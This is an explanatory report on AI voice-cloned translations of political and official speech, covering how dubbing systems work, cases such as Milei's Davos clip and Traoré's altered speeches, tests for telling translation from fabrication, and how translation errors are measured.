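# Checking AI voice translations of political and official speech

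## How does software make a politician speak another language?

A voice-cloned translation uses a synthetic copy of a speaker's voice to say their words in another language. Some versions also redraw the mouth so that the lips match the new words. Since about 2023, almost anyone with a video file has been able to make one. The same software can just as easily produce a fabrication, in which the cloned voice says something the speaker never said in any language. A viewer who doesn't understand the original speech has little evidence for telling a translation from a fabrication.

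A speech by Javier Milei, the president of Argentina, made the technique famous. Milei addressed the World Economic Forum in Davos in Spanish on 17 January 2024. The speech also had an English interpretation, which the speech archive American Rhetoric later used to check its transcript of Milei's *Address at the 54th Annual Meeting of the World Economic Forum* (2024). The next day Aaron Slodov, who runs the manufacturing company Atomic Industries, posted a different version on X, in which Milei himself seemed to be speaking English. In a caption reproduced by The Spectator Australia, Slodov credited the translation to HeyGen, a Los Angeles start-up that sells AI video tools, and called it "Better than the dubbed version". By the end of January the post had 75 million views and almost 240,000 likes, according to Combs's *Why the AI translation of Javier Milei’s WEF speech continues to dazzle*.

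On its customer page, HeyGen says that Milei himself used the product to translate the speech "in real-time" into English, French, Mandarin and Arabic. The news accounts don't support this. Combs names Slodov as the person who posted the clip and mentions no role for Milei or his office, and Slodov later described it as a good demo. Combs's wording suggests that Slodov ran the software, though he may have got the file from someone else. Either way, the clip looks like a private person's translation of a finished recording. There is no sign that Milei or his office approved it, as an authorised translation would require.

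### The cascade system, step by step

A cascade system transcribes speech, translates the text, then synthesises new speech from the translation. Researchers at Amazon described a dubbing system of this kind in January 2020, and commercial products still follow the same sequence, according to *Explaining auto dubbing* (Rijo, 2026).

In the pipeline that *PS-TTS* (2026) describes, a neural network first separates the voice from the background music. The software saves the background music, which is the only original sound in the finished video.

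A speech recogniser then turns the voice into text. Even a correct transcript loses everything the words don't carry, such as stress, pauses or sarcasm, and any errors pass into the later stages as if the speaker had said them. On YouTube, this step depends on the video's declared language, and a wrong setting produces a mistranslated dub. Transcribing the audio does have one advantage over translating a prepared text, which is that it includes the speaker's departures from the script. Milei's delivered speech includes a sentence on the influence of international organisations over the decisions of countries. That sentence is missing from the Spanish text on the Argentine government's website, according to a footnote in the American Rhetoric transcript.

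Next the software cuts the speech into segments, usually sentences, and marks when each begins and ends. It also groups the segments by speaker so that each person gets the right voice later. This step preserves the original's order and rough timing, but the software determines where the cuts fall. It has trouble when several people talk at once. Meta's dubbing tool, for instance, handles at most two speakers, and only if they do not talk over one another, which would rule out many parliamentary debates.

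Translation replaces every word, and even careful translators choose different ones. In the Forum's transcript, *Davos 2024* (2024), Milei warns that "the Western world is in danger", while American Rhetoric's version has "the West". Neither is a distortion, but any English quotation from Milei reflects a translator's choice of words.

The translated sentence also has to fit the time the original took, and translations often run longer or shorter. *Length Aware Speech Translation for Video Dubbing* (2025) describes a translation model that writes several versions of the same sentence at different lengths. A second model estimates how long each would take to say, without generating any audio, and the software picks the version closest to the original duration, subject to some rules that protect quality. *X-Dubbing* (2026) links translation and speech generation more closely by giving both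 a shared timing budget, then uses the synthesised speech as feedback to improve the translator. It was tested only on French-to-English monologues with one visible speaker. With either method, the wording depends partly on the time available, which could change the meaning of a political statement. For example, shortening "we would consider sending troops if our partners agreed" to "we would consider sending troops" would remove the condition that partners agree.

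The software then copies the speaker's voice. A "zero-shot" cloning system can copy a speaker who was not in its training data from a short sample, often a few seconds long. It converts the sample into numbers that describe how the voice sounds, which the speech generator uses to speak the translated text. For a public figure, the speech being translated supplies the sample. The copy keeps the timbre of the voice and often some of the accent, but the software has to predict how the person would pronounce words they may never have said.

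The generator then produces speech from the translation, and the software stretches or squeezes each utterance to fit its slot and mixes the result with the background sound. The new speech is entirely synthetic. How much of the speaker's delivery carries over depends on the product. In its April 2025 guidance, YouTube warned that its dubs did not transfer the tone and emotion of the original. A newer feature, Expressive Speech, which YouTube developed with Google DeepMind, does carry over pitch, intonation and energy. So anger in a dubbed speech may come from the speaker's delivery, or the generator may have produced it because it was a likely delivery for that text.

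Changing the lips is an optional last step. Buddhika Kottahachchi, who leads auto dubbing at YouTube, has described "intricate pixel-level changes" to the speaker's mouth. The rest of the picture stays as recorded, which probably explains much of the Milei clip's effect. Thomas, in *AI just changed the world. Again*, was struck that Milei's mannerisms and facial expressions were all still there, though he noted that some listeners found the accent a little odd.

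### Direct systems and live systems

A direct system translates speech into speech with a single model and doesn't require a text step. Well-known examples are SeamlessM4T, which Meta released in 2023, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Omni, from 2025. This design avoids passing an early transcription mistake down a chain of models. But the result can be harder to check, because a cascade always produces a transcript and a translated text, while a direct system doesn't have to, though many do output text alongside the audio.

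*Benchmarking Speech-to-Speech Translation Models* (Koudounas, Futami and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough comparison so far. The team, from Sony and Carnegie Mellon University, tested 1,248 combinations of system and language, covering ten languages to and from English, on 46 automatic measures. Neither design was better overall. Cascades preserved the speaker's voice and timing better because they use a dedicated speech generator, while direct systems sounded more natural. The best and worst systems differed by more than 30% on naturalness and on preserving the voice, but by only a few points on translation quality, so how much a translation sounds like the politician is a poor guide to how well it translates. Cascades were also only as good as their weakest component. The three-stage cascade matched the direct systems from French and Italian into English, but its performance dropped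 sharply from English into Hindi and Korean, where less speech data exists.

The same researchers asked native speakers to rate short clips. Some came from the European Parliament's multimedia centre and are the closest material in the study to official speech. For translation into English, a cascade that pairs the speech translator Voxtral with the voice generator Chatterbox tied with the human reference. For translation out of English, the human version won 89% of clips. No clip ran longer than about 30 seconds, so the ratings can't show whether a cloned voice drifts or errors accumulate over a whole address.

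Direct systems have their own difficulty with voices, which starts with their training data. Hardly anyone has recorded the same sentence in the same voice in two languages, so researchers use synthetic speech. One common collection, CVSS-T, has about 1,900 hours of speech clips in 21 languages, each paired with an English version that a voice-cloning program made. A direct system trained on these pairs therefore learns from imitations of the speakers' voices. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match between the original and translated voices, *Scaling Open Discrete Audio Foundation Models* (2026) cites scores of about 0.41 for Hibiki, a 2025 system from the French laboratory Kyutai, and about 0.30 for Meta's Seamless. *All In Good Time* (2026) improved the training data by remaking the English side of CVSS-T with a newer cloning model, which raised the average similarity of the pairs to 0.61.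 The two papers may measure similarity differently, however.

That last system belongs to a third group, the live systems, which start speaking before the speaker has finished the sentence. Word order makes this hard. In German, "we will not sign this agreement" comes out roughly as "we will this agreement not sign". The first four words are not enough to determine whether the government will sign the agreement, reject it or renegotiate it. The system can wait and fall behind, or it can guess and risk a mistake that it cannot take back because people have already heard it. *All In Good Time* addresses this in the training data by matching each piece of the translation with the stretch of original speech needed to determine it, so that the model learns when to wait and when to speak.

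Commercial live translation moved quickly over the past year, and Google's products show the pace:

- In December 2025 Yao, in *Bringing state-of-the-art Gemini translation capabilities to Google Translate* (2025), announced a test version that plays live translated speech through headphones.
- From 27 January 2026 Google (2026) opened speech translation in its Meet video calls to business customers on selected plans, after a limited trial.
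- In June came the model in Google's *Fluid, natural voice translation with Gemini 3.5 Live Translate*, which detects more than 70 languages and keeps the speaker's intonation, pacing and pitch.
- In October Meet extended live translation to 63 languages, with automatic detection, as Steele (2026) reported in *Google Meet expands real-time translation across 63 languages*.

Li and Crew's *Introducing Gemini 4 Live and Gemini 4 Live Translate* (2026), dated 2 December, describes the newest model. Google began moving Meet to it the same day, according to ケータイ Watch's *Google Meetの翻訳も「Gemini 4 Live Translate」へ、待機時間が2秒未満に短縮* (2026). In Google's tests, the first translated audio arrives after 1.83 seconds, down from 3.20 for the previous model. GeekRadar's *Google Translate starts speaking sooner* (2026) points out that in the same tests, individual words after the start arrive later on average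 than with the previous model, which may be because the new model waits for the verb.

For an official speech, the choice between live and recorded translation matters more than the choice between cascade and direct. With a recording, someone can read the transcript, correct the translation and listen to the dub before anyone else hears it. YouTube lets creators do this for each track. A live translation can be checked only after the audience has heard it. The Milei clip counts as a recording, despite HeyGen's description of it.

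### Can the audience notice the translator?

Subtitles, an interpreter's voice-over and a cloned voice can all carry the same translation, with the same mistakes. They differ in whether the audience can notice an intermediary between them and the speaker.

Subtitles make it obvious that a speech has been translated. The original voice plays in full with the translation as text underneath, so a viewer who knows some of the language can catch a discrepancy immediately. A voice-over also makes the translation obvious, because the second voice clearly belongs to someone else, usually trails the speaker a little, and often leaves the original faintly audible. HeyGen, in its marketing on X, treats the second voice as a defect to fix, complaining that "The original speaker's voice is drowned out by the interpreter". But hearing a separate interpreter helps a listener decide how far to trust a quotation,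 because a sentence that sounds wrong may be the interpreter's error.

A cloned voice removes that cue, and altered lips remove the next one. In November 2023 António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said an app had shown him giving a speech in "flawless Chinese", a language he does not speak. Audiences then have only what is attached to the clip, such as a caption, a logo or a platform's label, to warn them, and these are weak safeguards. Slodov told his readers in a caption that AI had translated Milei, but a copy of the video can circulate without the caption. Something similar had already happened in September 2023, when a Facebook page with more than 7,000 followers posted a clip of the footballer Lionel Messi under a caption praising his "clear and concise English". EDMO BELUX's *Video of Lionel Messi speaking fluent English was AI generated* identified the clip as AI-generated partly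 from the video tool's logo, which was still visible in the bottom corner.

Whether people can tell that a voice is machine-translated also depends on the setting. Someone who switches on translation in a Meet call knows that a machine is talking, however good the voice. The World Economic Forum's page for Milei's return the following year, *Special Address by Javier Milei, President of Argentina* (2025), offers the original audio alongside tracks in seven languages and subtitled versions in three. A viewer there can switch to the Spanish in one click, whatever voice the English track uses. A clip separated from that page and shared in a feed gives its audience no such clues.

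### How common automatic dubbing has become

Most people are likely to meet machine-translated speech through automatic dubbing, a wider category than voice-cloned translation because some of it uses stock voices. Rijo traces YouTube's version to Aloud, a tool that an internal Google incubator released in March 2022 with output only in Spanish and Portuguese. YouTube was testing it with hundreds of creators by June 2023 and widened access to hundreds of thousands in September 2024. On 4 February 2026 it declared the feature "available to everyone", in 27 languages. English videos can be dubbed into 20 languages, while videos in most of the others can only be dubbed into English.

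Rijo reported in September 2026 that AI dubbing had 6 million viewers a day. In February 2025, YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, wrote that viewers choosing a dubbed language made up more than 40% of watch time on videos with dubbed audio. That percentage excludes videos without a dub, so it is a poor guide to viewing across YouTube as a whole. Both figures come from YouTube, and no outsider has audited them.

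Meta launched AI dubbing for short videos on Facebook and Instagram in August 2025, in English and Spanish, and added Hindi and Portuguese that October. Creators have to request the dubs, which use a clone of their voice and, if they choose, alter their lip movements. YouTube turns dubbing on by default for eligible creators, so a ministry or party with an eligible channel may well be publishing translations of its leader that nobody in the office has listened to. None of the published figures count political or official speech separately.

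## What separates a translated speech from a fabricated one?

The synthetic voice does not separate them, because both kinds of clip have one, sometimes from the same supplier. ElevenLabs, a company that sells voice cloning, helped the American podcaster Lex Fridman dub his January 2025 interview with Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, as Fridman explains in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Volodymyr Zelenskyy*. According to GNET, a research network that studies extremism online, neo-Nazi accounts have used the same company's tools to make Hitler speak English. Learning that a clip is "AI" therefore settles little. Four other questions settle more:

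- **Attribution:** did the person named say this, in some language, on the occasion claimed?
- **Fidelity:** does the translation say what the original said?
- **Consent:** did the speaker, or the speaker's office, agree to it?
- **Disclosure:** does the audience know that it is hearing a translation in a synthetic voice?

If there was no original speech, a clip's fidelity can't be checked. Apart from that, a clip can pass any one of these tests and fail the others.

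| Case | Attribution | Fidelity | Consent | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modi's AI summit speech, 2026 | Yes | Not known | Yes | Yes, as a showcase for AI |
| Modi's interview with Fridman, 2025 | Yes | Human translators took part | Yes, at least afterwards | Yes |
| Zelensky's interview with Fridman, 2025 | Yes | Humans took part | No clear answer on air | Yes |
| Mayor Adams's robocalls, 2023 | Approved message | Not known | Yes | No |
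| Manoj Tiwari's election videos, 2020 | Disputed | Disputed | Party approved, then denied it | No |
| Trump's Fannie Mae advert, 2026 | No | No translation involved | Yes | Yes, in small print |
| Ousmane Sonko in English, 2024 | Yes, but in 2021 | Yes | No sign of it | No, and misidentified |
| Hitler in English, since 2024 | Broadly yes | Often poor | Impossible | Unclear |
| Traoré's school speech, 2025 | In part | No | No sign of it | Not known |
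| Niger's prime minister on Kenya | No | No | No | No |
| Operation Overload, 2025 | No | Nothing to translate | No | No |

### Translations with the speaker's blessing

The clearest examples of authorised translation are speeches by Narendra Modi, India's prime minister. In December 2023 he spoke in Hindi at an event in Varanasi while Bhashini, the Indian government's translation platform, translated the speech into Tamil in real time, according to India's Press Information Bureau. He told the crowd he hoped "it makes it easier for me to reach you", so they knew a machine was translating. In 2024 NDTV reported that eight accounts on X were carrying AI-dubbed versions of his speeches, each in a different Indian language. On 19 February 2026 he addressed the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi with live dubbing in 11 languages, and the videos then appeared on his own social media accounts, according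 to DT Next's *AI-enabled sign language interpretation, live dubbing of PM's speech* (2026).

Modi clearly consented to the AI translations of his speech, so his office has to answer for any mistake in the Odia version. But that consent doesn't make the Odia version accurate. An office that controls 11 versions of a speech could also tailor them to different audiences, and few listeners would ever compare two of them.

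Consent is less clear in Fridman's interview with Zelensky. Nearly two hours in, Fridman told him that ElevenLabs had trained an AI to dub him "in your voice". Zelensky neither objected nor agreed, and the talk moved on to the war, though his staff may have settled the matter off air. Zelensky had opened the interview by explaining why he would not conduct it in Russian, a language he speaks perfectly. The people bombing his country speak it, he said, and "I would like to give an interview in Ukrainian". He was willing to use Russian now and then. Fridman released a full Russian dub anyway, alongside Ukrainian and English ones, so Russian listeners can hear Zelensky give the whole interview in the language he had declined to conduct it in. Even if every sentence in that dub is accurate, it removes the political statement he made by choosing Ukrainian.

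Modi's consent is clearer, although his approval came after the fact. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Narendra Modi*, Fridman credits a team of translators and "AI voice cloning in English". On 23 March 2025, Modi told his followers on X that the podcast was available in several more Indian languages and urged them to listen, according to narendramodi.in's *PM Modi’s podcast with Lex Fridman now available in multiple languages* (2025).

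Fridman disclosed the dubbing at the start of both episodes and kept the original speech available, which is more than most publishers do. But the dub plays by default, and the track with the original mixed-language recording is oddly labeled "English (UK)" for Zelensky and "Hindi Latin" for Modi. A viewer who skipped the introduction is unlikely to look for it there.

### A false impression without a false word

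In October 2023 Eric Adams, then mayor of New York, told reporters that he had been sending robocalls in languages such as Mandarin and Yiddish, using a synthetic version of his own voice. The calls promoted city hiring events but did not mention AI, or that Adams speaks only English, according to an Associated Press story in Fortune (2023). Albert Fox Cahn, who runs the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a New York watchdog, objected that the mayor was "making deepfakes of himself" (Governing, 2023).

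The job fair information in the mayor's Mandarin call seems harmless, but the call gives the false impression that he can talk to Mandarin speakers himself, even if no sentence in it says so. Politicians value that impression. On the eve of the 2020 Delhi election, the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) circulated two videos of its Delhi leader, Manoj Tiwari, one in English and one in Haryanvi, a dialect of Hindi. VICE's *We've Just Seen the First Use of Deepfakes in an Indian Election* (2020) quotes Neelkant Bakshi, who helped run the party's social media, as saying that housewives on WhatsApp had found it heartening "to watch our leader speak my language". By his count, the videos went to 5,800 WhatsApp groups and reached about 15 million people.

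The Tiwari videos came before cheap voice cloning. A dubbing artist imitated his voice, and software matched his lips to the new words. His party, the BJP, had approved the script, but accounts differ on whether Tiwari had said anything like it. According to an MIT summary of the case, he promoted the BJP and criticised Delhi's chief minister in the Hindi original, which would make the new versions something like translations. The Logical Indian's *Manoj Tiwari's Fabricated Video Was Not 'Deepfake', But Definitely Fake* (2020) traces the footage to an old clip about India's citizenship law. VICE also wrote that the videos showed him saying things he never said. If these two accounts are right, the party fabricated a speech by its own leader.

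Donald Trump's advert for Fannie Mae, the mortgage company under US government control, is a clearer example of the same thing. The one-minute spot ran in January 2026, with a clone of Trump's voice reading a script about home ownership (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *An AI-generated version of Trump's voice is used in ad*). Trump posted it on his X account in September, eight weeks before the midterm elections. A line at the bottom, which The Daily Beast called small, reads "The audio of President Trump is AI-generated and used with permission." The political writer Gabe Fleisher wondered why the makers had not simply had Trump "say the words" (Raw Story, 2026, *'Impeach': Eye-opening disclaimer spotted in new Trump ad bragging about 'American dream'*).

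The advert passes on consent and disclosure but fails on attribution, so it is a fabrication under this report's definition, even though Trump's own account published it. Politicians have long put their names to words that other people wrote, and the public can fairly hold Trump to this script as it could to a press release. But nobody should cite the advert as a recording of him speaking.

### Real words, no permission

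After Senegal's election in 2024, a clip spread on Facebook of a man telling France, in English, to leave his country alone. The posts presented him as the new president. Full Fact's *New Senegal president did not tell France to ‘leave us alone’* identified him as Ousmane Sonko, an opposition leader speaking French at a press conference in 2021. Someone had used AI to translate his speech into English. Africa Check told Full Fact that the translation was correct, but the clip still misled people, because an opposition politician's demand is not a new government's policy. The attribution test therefore has to cover the speaker's name and the occasion as well as the words.

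GNET reports that users make the Hitler clips by uploading short pieces of archive audio to a cloning service, which returns an English version with the original's rhythm and tone. Most clips run under 30 seconds and pair the voice with popular music and a soft silhouette, with no swastika for a platform's filters to detect. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a think tank that tracks extremism, had counted more than 50 million views by September 2024. Media Matters (2024), a left-leaning group that monitors American media, found many of the translations poor.

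The Hitler clips would be objectionable even if his estate had consented to them. Even a clip with every sentence correctly translated can misrepresent the original speech, since the editors choose half a minute in which he sounds like a misunderstood patriot and leave out the rest. An accurate translation of hateful propaganda is also still hateful propaganda. The four tests identify what kind of claim a clip makes about the past, but they don't determine whether anyone should publish it.

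### Nothing behind the voice

Fabricated speeches often use real footage. Operation Overload, a Russia-aligned campaign that impersonates news organisations and experts, posted at least 135 items on X in the first three months of 2025. In roughly 40% of the videos, apparently genuine footage of academics, reporters or police officers carries AI-generated audio of things they never said, according to ISD's *Stolen voices* (2025). The operation cloned academics' voices about four times as often as those of people in other fields. ISD attributes this to viewers respecting a professor's title without knowing the professor's face or voice. Only one item reached a large real audience, a false story about the US aid agency USAID that drew more than 4 million views. But CheckFirst's *Operation Overload* counted nearly 600 pieces of falsified content after September 2024.

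A speech can be fabricated without cloning anyone's voice. In one clip, a prime minister of Niger seems to lecture Kenya's president. The footage came from an African Development Bank video in which he spoke French while an interpreter spoke over him in English. Africa Check found that someone had dubbed a section of it with a new English voice that was neither his nor the interpreter's. The trick works because audiences are used to trusting a stranger's voice when they listen to a foreign leader.

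### Why attribution should carry the most weight

The other three tests lose most of their value when attribution fails. Fidelity can't be measured without an original speech, and any consent the speaker gave was for a script, not a translation. Disclosure can even do harm, because a notice reading "translated with AI" on an invented speech leads viewers to believe there was an original.

The failures also differ in how easily a publisher can repair them. An editor can correct a bad translation, add a missing label, or seek the speaker's approval afterwards, as Modi's endorsement shows. The only remedy for an invented sentence is to withdraw it.

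A notice that the audio is synthetic doesn't separate a translated speech from a fabricated one. It would be equally true of the Fannie Mae advert and of Modi's summit speech in Tamil, which differ in whether the man gave the speech. There is still a fair case for putting disclosure first, because unlike the other tests it directly affects what the audience believes while it watches. Matthew Wright, who directs a cybersecurity centre at the Rochester Institute of Technology, told VICE that deepfake campaigning was "a potentially positive use case as long as there is disclosure".

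Consent should probably be the least important criterion for speech made in public office. If it were the most important, politicians could decide which of their remarks foreigners get to hear. Unauthorised translations of a minister's domestic speeches are especially needed when the minister sounds moderate abroad and belligerent at home.

Attribution is also the test that works best where genuine and invented clips mix. Captain Ibrahim Traoré, the military ruler of Burkina Faso, gives his speeches mainly in French, but English-language videos of him are common. Many are AI translations of things he said in French or Dioula, according to *TikTok audio featuring Trump, Traoré commenting on Africa’s independence, AI-generated*, by the West African fact-checking organisation Dubawa. The exchange with Trump examined in that report was invented. Dubawa's *Traore’s video addressing African youth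 after Uganda election, AI-generated* identifies another invention, an address supposedly given after Uganda's 2026 election. The fact that Traoré doesn't normally speak English can't distinguish these clips from honest translations, but checking for the original speech can.

A recording or an official transcript can settle whether a speech was translated or fabricated. Checkers identified a clip in which Pope Leo XIV seemed to address Traoré as fake after reading the Vatican's English transcript, which did not mention Africa (Full Fact, *Clip of Pope Leo XIV addressing Burkina Faso leader is fake*). Failing to find an original is weaker evidence. The specialists in Full Fact's *Footage showing Burkina Faso leader is likely deepfake* were confident that AI had altered a speech by Traoré, but could not say exactly how without the source footage.

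### Is a cloned voice a false record even when the words are right?

Cahn's remark about Adams points to an objection that would eliminate the distinction between translated and fabricated speech. A recording of a voice used to be good evidence because somebody had to make the sounds. Hearing Javier Milei's voice speak English therefore seems to be evidence that he spoke English, which he did not. On this view, accurate words don't make the recording genuine, just as a forged signature isn't genuine because the person dictated the letter. Every voice-cloned translation would then be a fabrication, and defining fabrication by the words alone would only hide this.

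Interpreters have long spoken in the first person. When an interpreter at a summit says "I will not sign", nobody thinks the interpreter is refusing to sign. Newspapers likewise print English sentences in quotation marks when the speaker used Ukrainian. Neither practice is a lie, because the audience understands that it is getting the content of the speech and not the original sounds.

How far an interpreted quotation can be trusted depends on how carefully it was translated and checked, not on whose voice delivers it. CBS used three independent interpreters for its own Zelensky interview. One worked live, another translated the whole video afterwards, and a third sat with the editors to verify the cuts. Fridman, by contrast, complained that his human interpreter had translated "partially and poorly". A cloned voice reading a text that three people had checked would be a better guide to Zelensky's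 words than a struggling human interpreter.

The reply holds only if the audience knows that someone has translated the speech. With a cloned voice, they can know this only from a notice, so an undisclosed clone is the false record described in the objection. Adams's robocalls fail because they carried no notice, however harmless their content.

A cloned voice can also mislead listeners about the speaker's delivery. Listeners don't treat an interpreter's flat tone as evidence of the speaker's mood, but they might treat a clone's synthetic anger that way. A generator can also smooth over a stumble that a voter might want to know about. A journalist can reasonably quote the words of a well-checked cloned translation if they are marked as a translation, but only the original speech is good evidence of how the person sounded.

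### The partly altered translation

Traoré's address at Burkina Faso's 2025 School Excellence Day is a hard case because the speech was real. In French, he urged young people to take up science and rely on themselves. The viral English version covers the same themes in harsher terms. In it, he asks whether Africans have become "dumber" and spends more time attacking entertainment culture and foreign funding priorities. Dubawa concluded that the clip was "not just a translation but a reframed interpretation".

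Each test gives an unclear result for a clip like this. He did give the speech, on that day and on that subject, so a viewer who finds the French footage will see him making broadly the same argument and may stop checking. An "AI translation" label would be accurate for most of the clip. Permission to translate the speech would not cover the added lines, but it might well appear to. Fabricators can exploit the same confusion without translating anything, because a viewer who recognises the genuine opening has little reason to doubt what follows. ISD warns that Operation Overload's mixture of real footage and cloned audio makes it hard to tell when someone has "artificially created or extended" a speech.

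A reporter should judge the sentence that people are quoting, not the clip as a whole. If that sentence has no counterpart in the original, it is a fabrication, even if the rest of the clip is faithful. If the original says something weaker, the test is whether anyone could fairly hold the speaker to the stronger version. Suppose a minister says "we will review the base agreement". A dub that has her promising to "re-examine" it is fine, but one that has her promising to "end" it commits her to something she did not promise. A reporter should treat that promise as never made, even though the mistake began as a translation.

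That rule works well for commitments and less well for rhetoric. A jab about people getting dumber doesn't commit Traoré to anything, and translators can disagree about whether a vivid paraphrase distorts it. In such cases, a single verdict of "true" or "fake" will mislead someone, so it is more honest to list the lines that the translation added or sharpened.

Motive is a poor guide for telling a translated speech from a fabricated one. An office can correct a machine's translation before dubbing, an uploader can insert a sentence at the same step, and the translation model might embellish the speech on its own. The finished clip may look the same in each case. A checker can establish what changed long before establishing why, and the audience needs to know what changed more urgently than why.

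### When a real speech is dismissed as fake

A cloned translation also gives people a reason to disbelieve things that a politician did say. Traoré addressed hundreds of members of the VDP, the civilian volunteers who fight alongside Burkina Faso's army. Someone translated the speech into English with a voice-matching tool, and a BBC journalist called the resulting video AI-generated and "fake". But West Africa Weekly pointed out that a local television station, BF1 Télévision, had posted a full recording on YouTube. The journalist was right that AI had made the audio, but the speech was real. He also accused the government of paying influencers to spread AI propaganda, which could be true even if the speech is real. The recording also doesn't show by itself that the English was accurate line by line.

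A politician who regrets a speech could make the same mistake on purpose. Most foreigners will have heard the speech only in a synthetic voice, so the politician could truthfully say "that video is AI", and a perfectly accurate deepfake detector would confirm it. The denial would still mislead people about whether the politician said those things. People often call the advantage this gives liars the "liar's dividend", and translation makes it unusually easy to exploit because the video really is synthetic.

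A speaker's own side can also disown a translation. After the Tiwari videos drew criticism, Bakshi, who had boasted to VICE about how well they worked, told another outlet that somebody had altered a Facebook video of Tiwari and sent it to the party. "BJP is the victim of this technology", he said, in a quotation that The Logical Indian preserved. His earlier boast makes that very hard to believe. The party could not have used this excuse if it had published the videos on its own accounts, as Modi's office does with his dubs.

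Reporters can make such denials harder by asking whether the speaker disputes the voice, the words or having given permission. Full Fact handled this well with the Sonko clip, telling readers both that someone had altered the video with AI and that Sonko had said the words. Publishers of unauthorised translations can help by linking to the original speech and giving the time the quoted passage begins, so that a politician who calls the dub a fake still has to account for the recording.

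## How often do AI translations get official speech wrong?

Ding's *Machine interpreting competitiveness* (2026), the most careful recent test, suggests about one serious error every 90 seconds in a prepared speech and one every 40 seconds in an unscripted interview. Yuanyuan Ding, who trains interpreters in Monterey, tested five commercial systems from English into Chinese in February 2026, and these rates are for one of the strongest. The best human interpreters also made serious errors, but fewer, and their errors were mostly omissions, whereas the machines tended to give a wrong translation. Other studies report much better or much worse results, partly because they define errors differently.

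### What a faithful translation has to keep

Fidelity is how closely a translation matches the original's meaning, commitments, certainty, omissions and tone. Omissions matter because officials choose what to leave unsaid. If a minister condemns an attack without naming the attacker, a translation that adds the name is unfaithful, even if everybody knows who did it.

The definition concerns meaning more than wording. If a foreign minister says "We do not rule out talks if the ceasefire holds until 15 March", a translation meaning "We may still hold talks, provided the ceasefire lasts to 15 March" changes most of the words but commits her to the same thing. Daniel Gile, an interpreting scholar, distinguishes a speaker's message from secondary information, which accompanies it because of how a language works or how a person talks. He lets interpreters add or drop secondary information when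 that helps convey the message, and live interpreters do this all the time. *Toward Machine Interpreting* (Sperber, de Seyssel and colleagues, 2025), a review by Apple researchers of how human interpreters work, describes current speech translation systems as "rather static" by comparison.

Official speech leaves less room for that freedom, because details that would be secondary in a lecture are often the main point. Christina Schäffner, who studied political texts in translation, pointed out that when people in one country react to a statement made in another, they are usually reacting to a translation. Hedges and negations determine what a speaker has promised. Journalists quote numbers, dates and names on their own, so readers have no context that would reveal a mistranslation. In a sentence such as "we have not decided *yet*", the emphasis can be the newsworthy part.

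Deliberate ambiguity is probably the hardest thing to keep in translation, and a translator who resolves it changes the policy. In 1967 the UN Security Council called for Israeli forces to withdraw "from territories occupied in the recent conflict". The English leaves open whether that means all of the territories. The French version has "des territoires occupés", which reads more naturally as "from the occupied territories", and diplomats and lawyers have argued about the difference ever since.

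Fluency matters less than accuracy. Ding cites a 1993 survey in which conference delegates gave their highest ratings to a sense consistent with the original, correct terminology and logical cohesion, and their lowest to grammar, a native accent and a pleasant voice. Listeners may suspect an error when a sentence is clumsy, but they have no such clue when a smooth sentence contains the wrong date, and a cloned voice also makes the sentence sound like the speaker.

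### Four ways to get one sentence wrong

Henri Barik, who studied interpreters' mistakes around 1970, sorted them into omissions, additions and substitutions. Researchers still use his categories, but these don't show how serious an error is, so a second scheme, Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), has become common for grading severity. MQM groups errors into dimensions including accuracy, fluency, terminology and style, according to W3C, the web standards body. The evaluator then gives each error a severity level. The default penalties are 0 points for a neutral remark, 1 for a minor error, 5 for a major error and 25 for a critical error, according to *Preliminary Stage*, part of the scheme's documentation.

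Here are four faulty versions of the minister's sentence, each of them perfectly fluent. All four are accuracy errors in MQM.

| Faulty version | What changed | Barik's type | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We rule out talks if the ceasefire holds until 15 March" | Loses "not" and reverses the position | Omission | Critical (25) |
| "We will hold talks if the ceasefire holds until 15 March" | Turns a possibility into a promise | Substitution | Critical (25) |
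| "We do not rule out direct talks if the ceasefire holds until 15 March" | Supplies a detail the minister left out | Addition | Major (5) |
| "We do not rule out talks if the ceasefire holds until 5 March" | Moves the deadline | Substitution | Major (5) |

The severity levels are judgements, and someone who knew the conflict might change them. The word "direct" is nearly harmless where the two sides already meet, but it could bring down a government that has sworn never to meet the enemy face to face. A fifth version, "We are not excluding of the talks if ceasefire is holding until 15 March", sounds worse than any of the four in the table, but it is the only one a newspaper could safely paraphrase. An MQM evaluator would probably mark three minor fluency errors in it, for 3 points.

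To get a score, the evaluator multiplies each error's severity points by a weight for its type, normally 1, and adds up the results. The formula, as the translation software maker translate5 sets it out, is:

score = 100 × (1 − penalty points ÷ number of words)

with a floor of zero. In a 1,000-word speech with no other mistakes, losing the "not" costs 25 points and leaves a score of 97.5. Most people would take that for an excellent translation, but it has the government refusing the talks it was offering. Twenty-five clumsy phrases would produce the same 97.5. The score works well for comparing translation suppliers over thousands of pages. For a single official speech, it is more useful to know whether there is any critical error at all.

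The European Parliament penalizes the worst errors more heavily than MQM does. Its *Evaluation of translation assignments* (2024), which explains how it marks written work by outside contractors, uses multipliers of 50 for a minor error, 150 for a major one and 1,500 for a critical one, which makes the text unfit for use. It divides by the number of characters instead of words. If the error type has a weight of 1, one critical error reduces the mark to zero in a sample of 1,500 characters or fewer. In a sample of 6,000 characters, or roughly 1,000 English words, it takes off 25 marks, ten times the MQM penalty. But the evaluators mark only a randomly chosen sample, which may not include the sentence about the talks.

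### Prepared speeches and unscripted answers

Ding used a speech on AI that Rishi Sunak gave as British prime minister in October 2023 and a January 2026 interview with Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. She took about 15 minutes of each, split it into two halves and slowed the recordings by 10%. Fourteen professional interpreters and 12 advanced students interpreted the material into Chinese without preparation, as did the five systems, from Tencent, Microsoft, Youdao, iFlyrec and Doubao. She and a second expert then counted errors, treating five minor ones as equal to one major one. An error counted as major if it distorted, contradicted or omitted a key message.

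On Sunak's speech, the best system beat 22 of the 26 interpreters on the first half and 21 on the second. Two other systems scored within the human range, and two did worse than every interpreter, including the students. On the interview, the system that did best on the speech beat only 3 interpreters on the first half and 6 on the second, where another system beat 10. Ministers give both speeches and interviews, and an office impressed by a machine translation of a keynote may go on to use the same system for a press conference.

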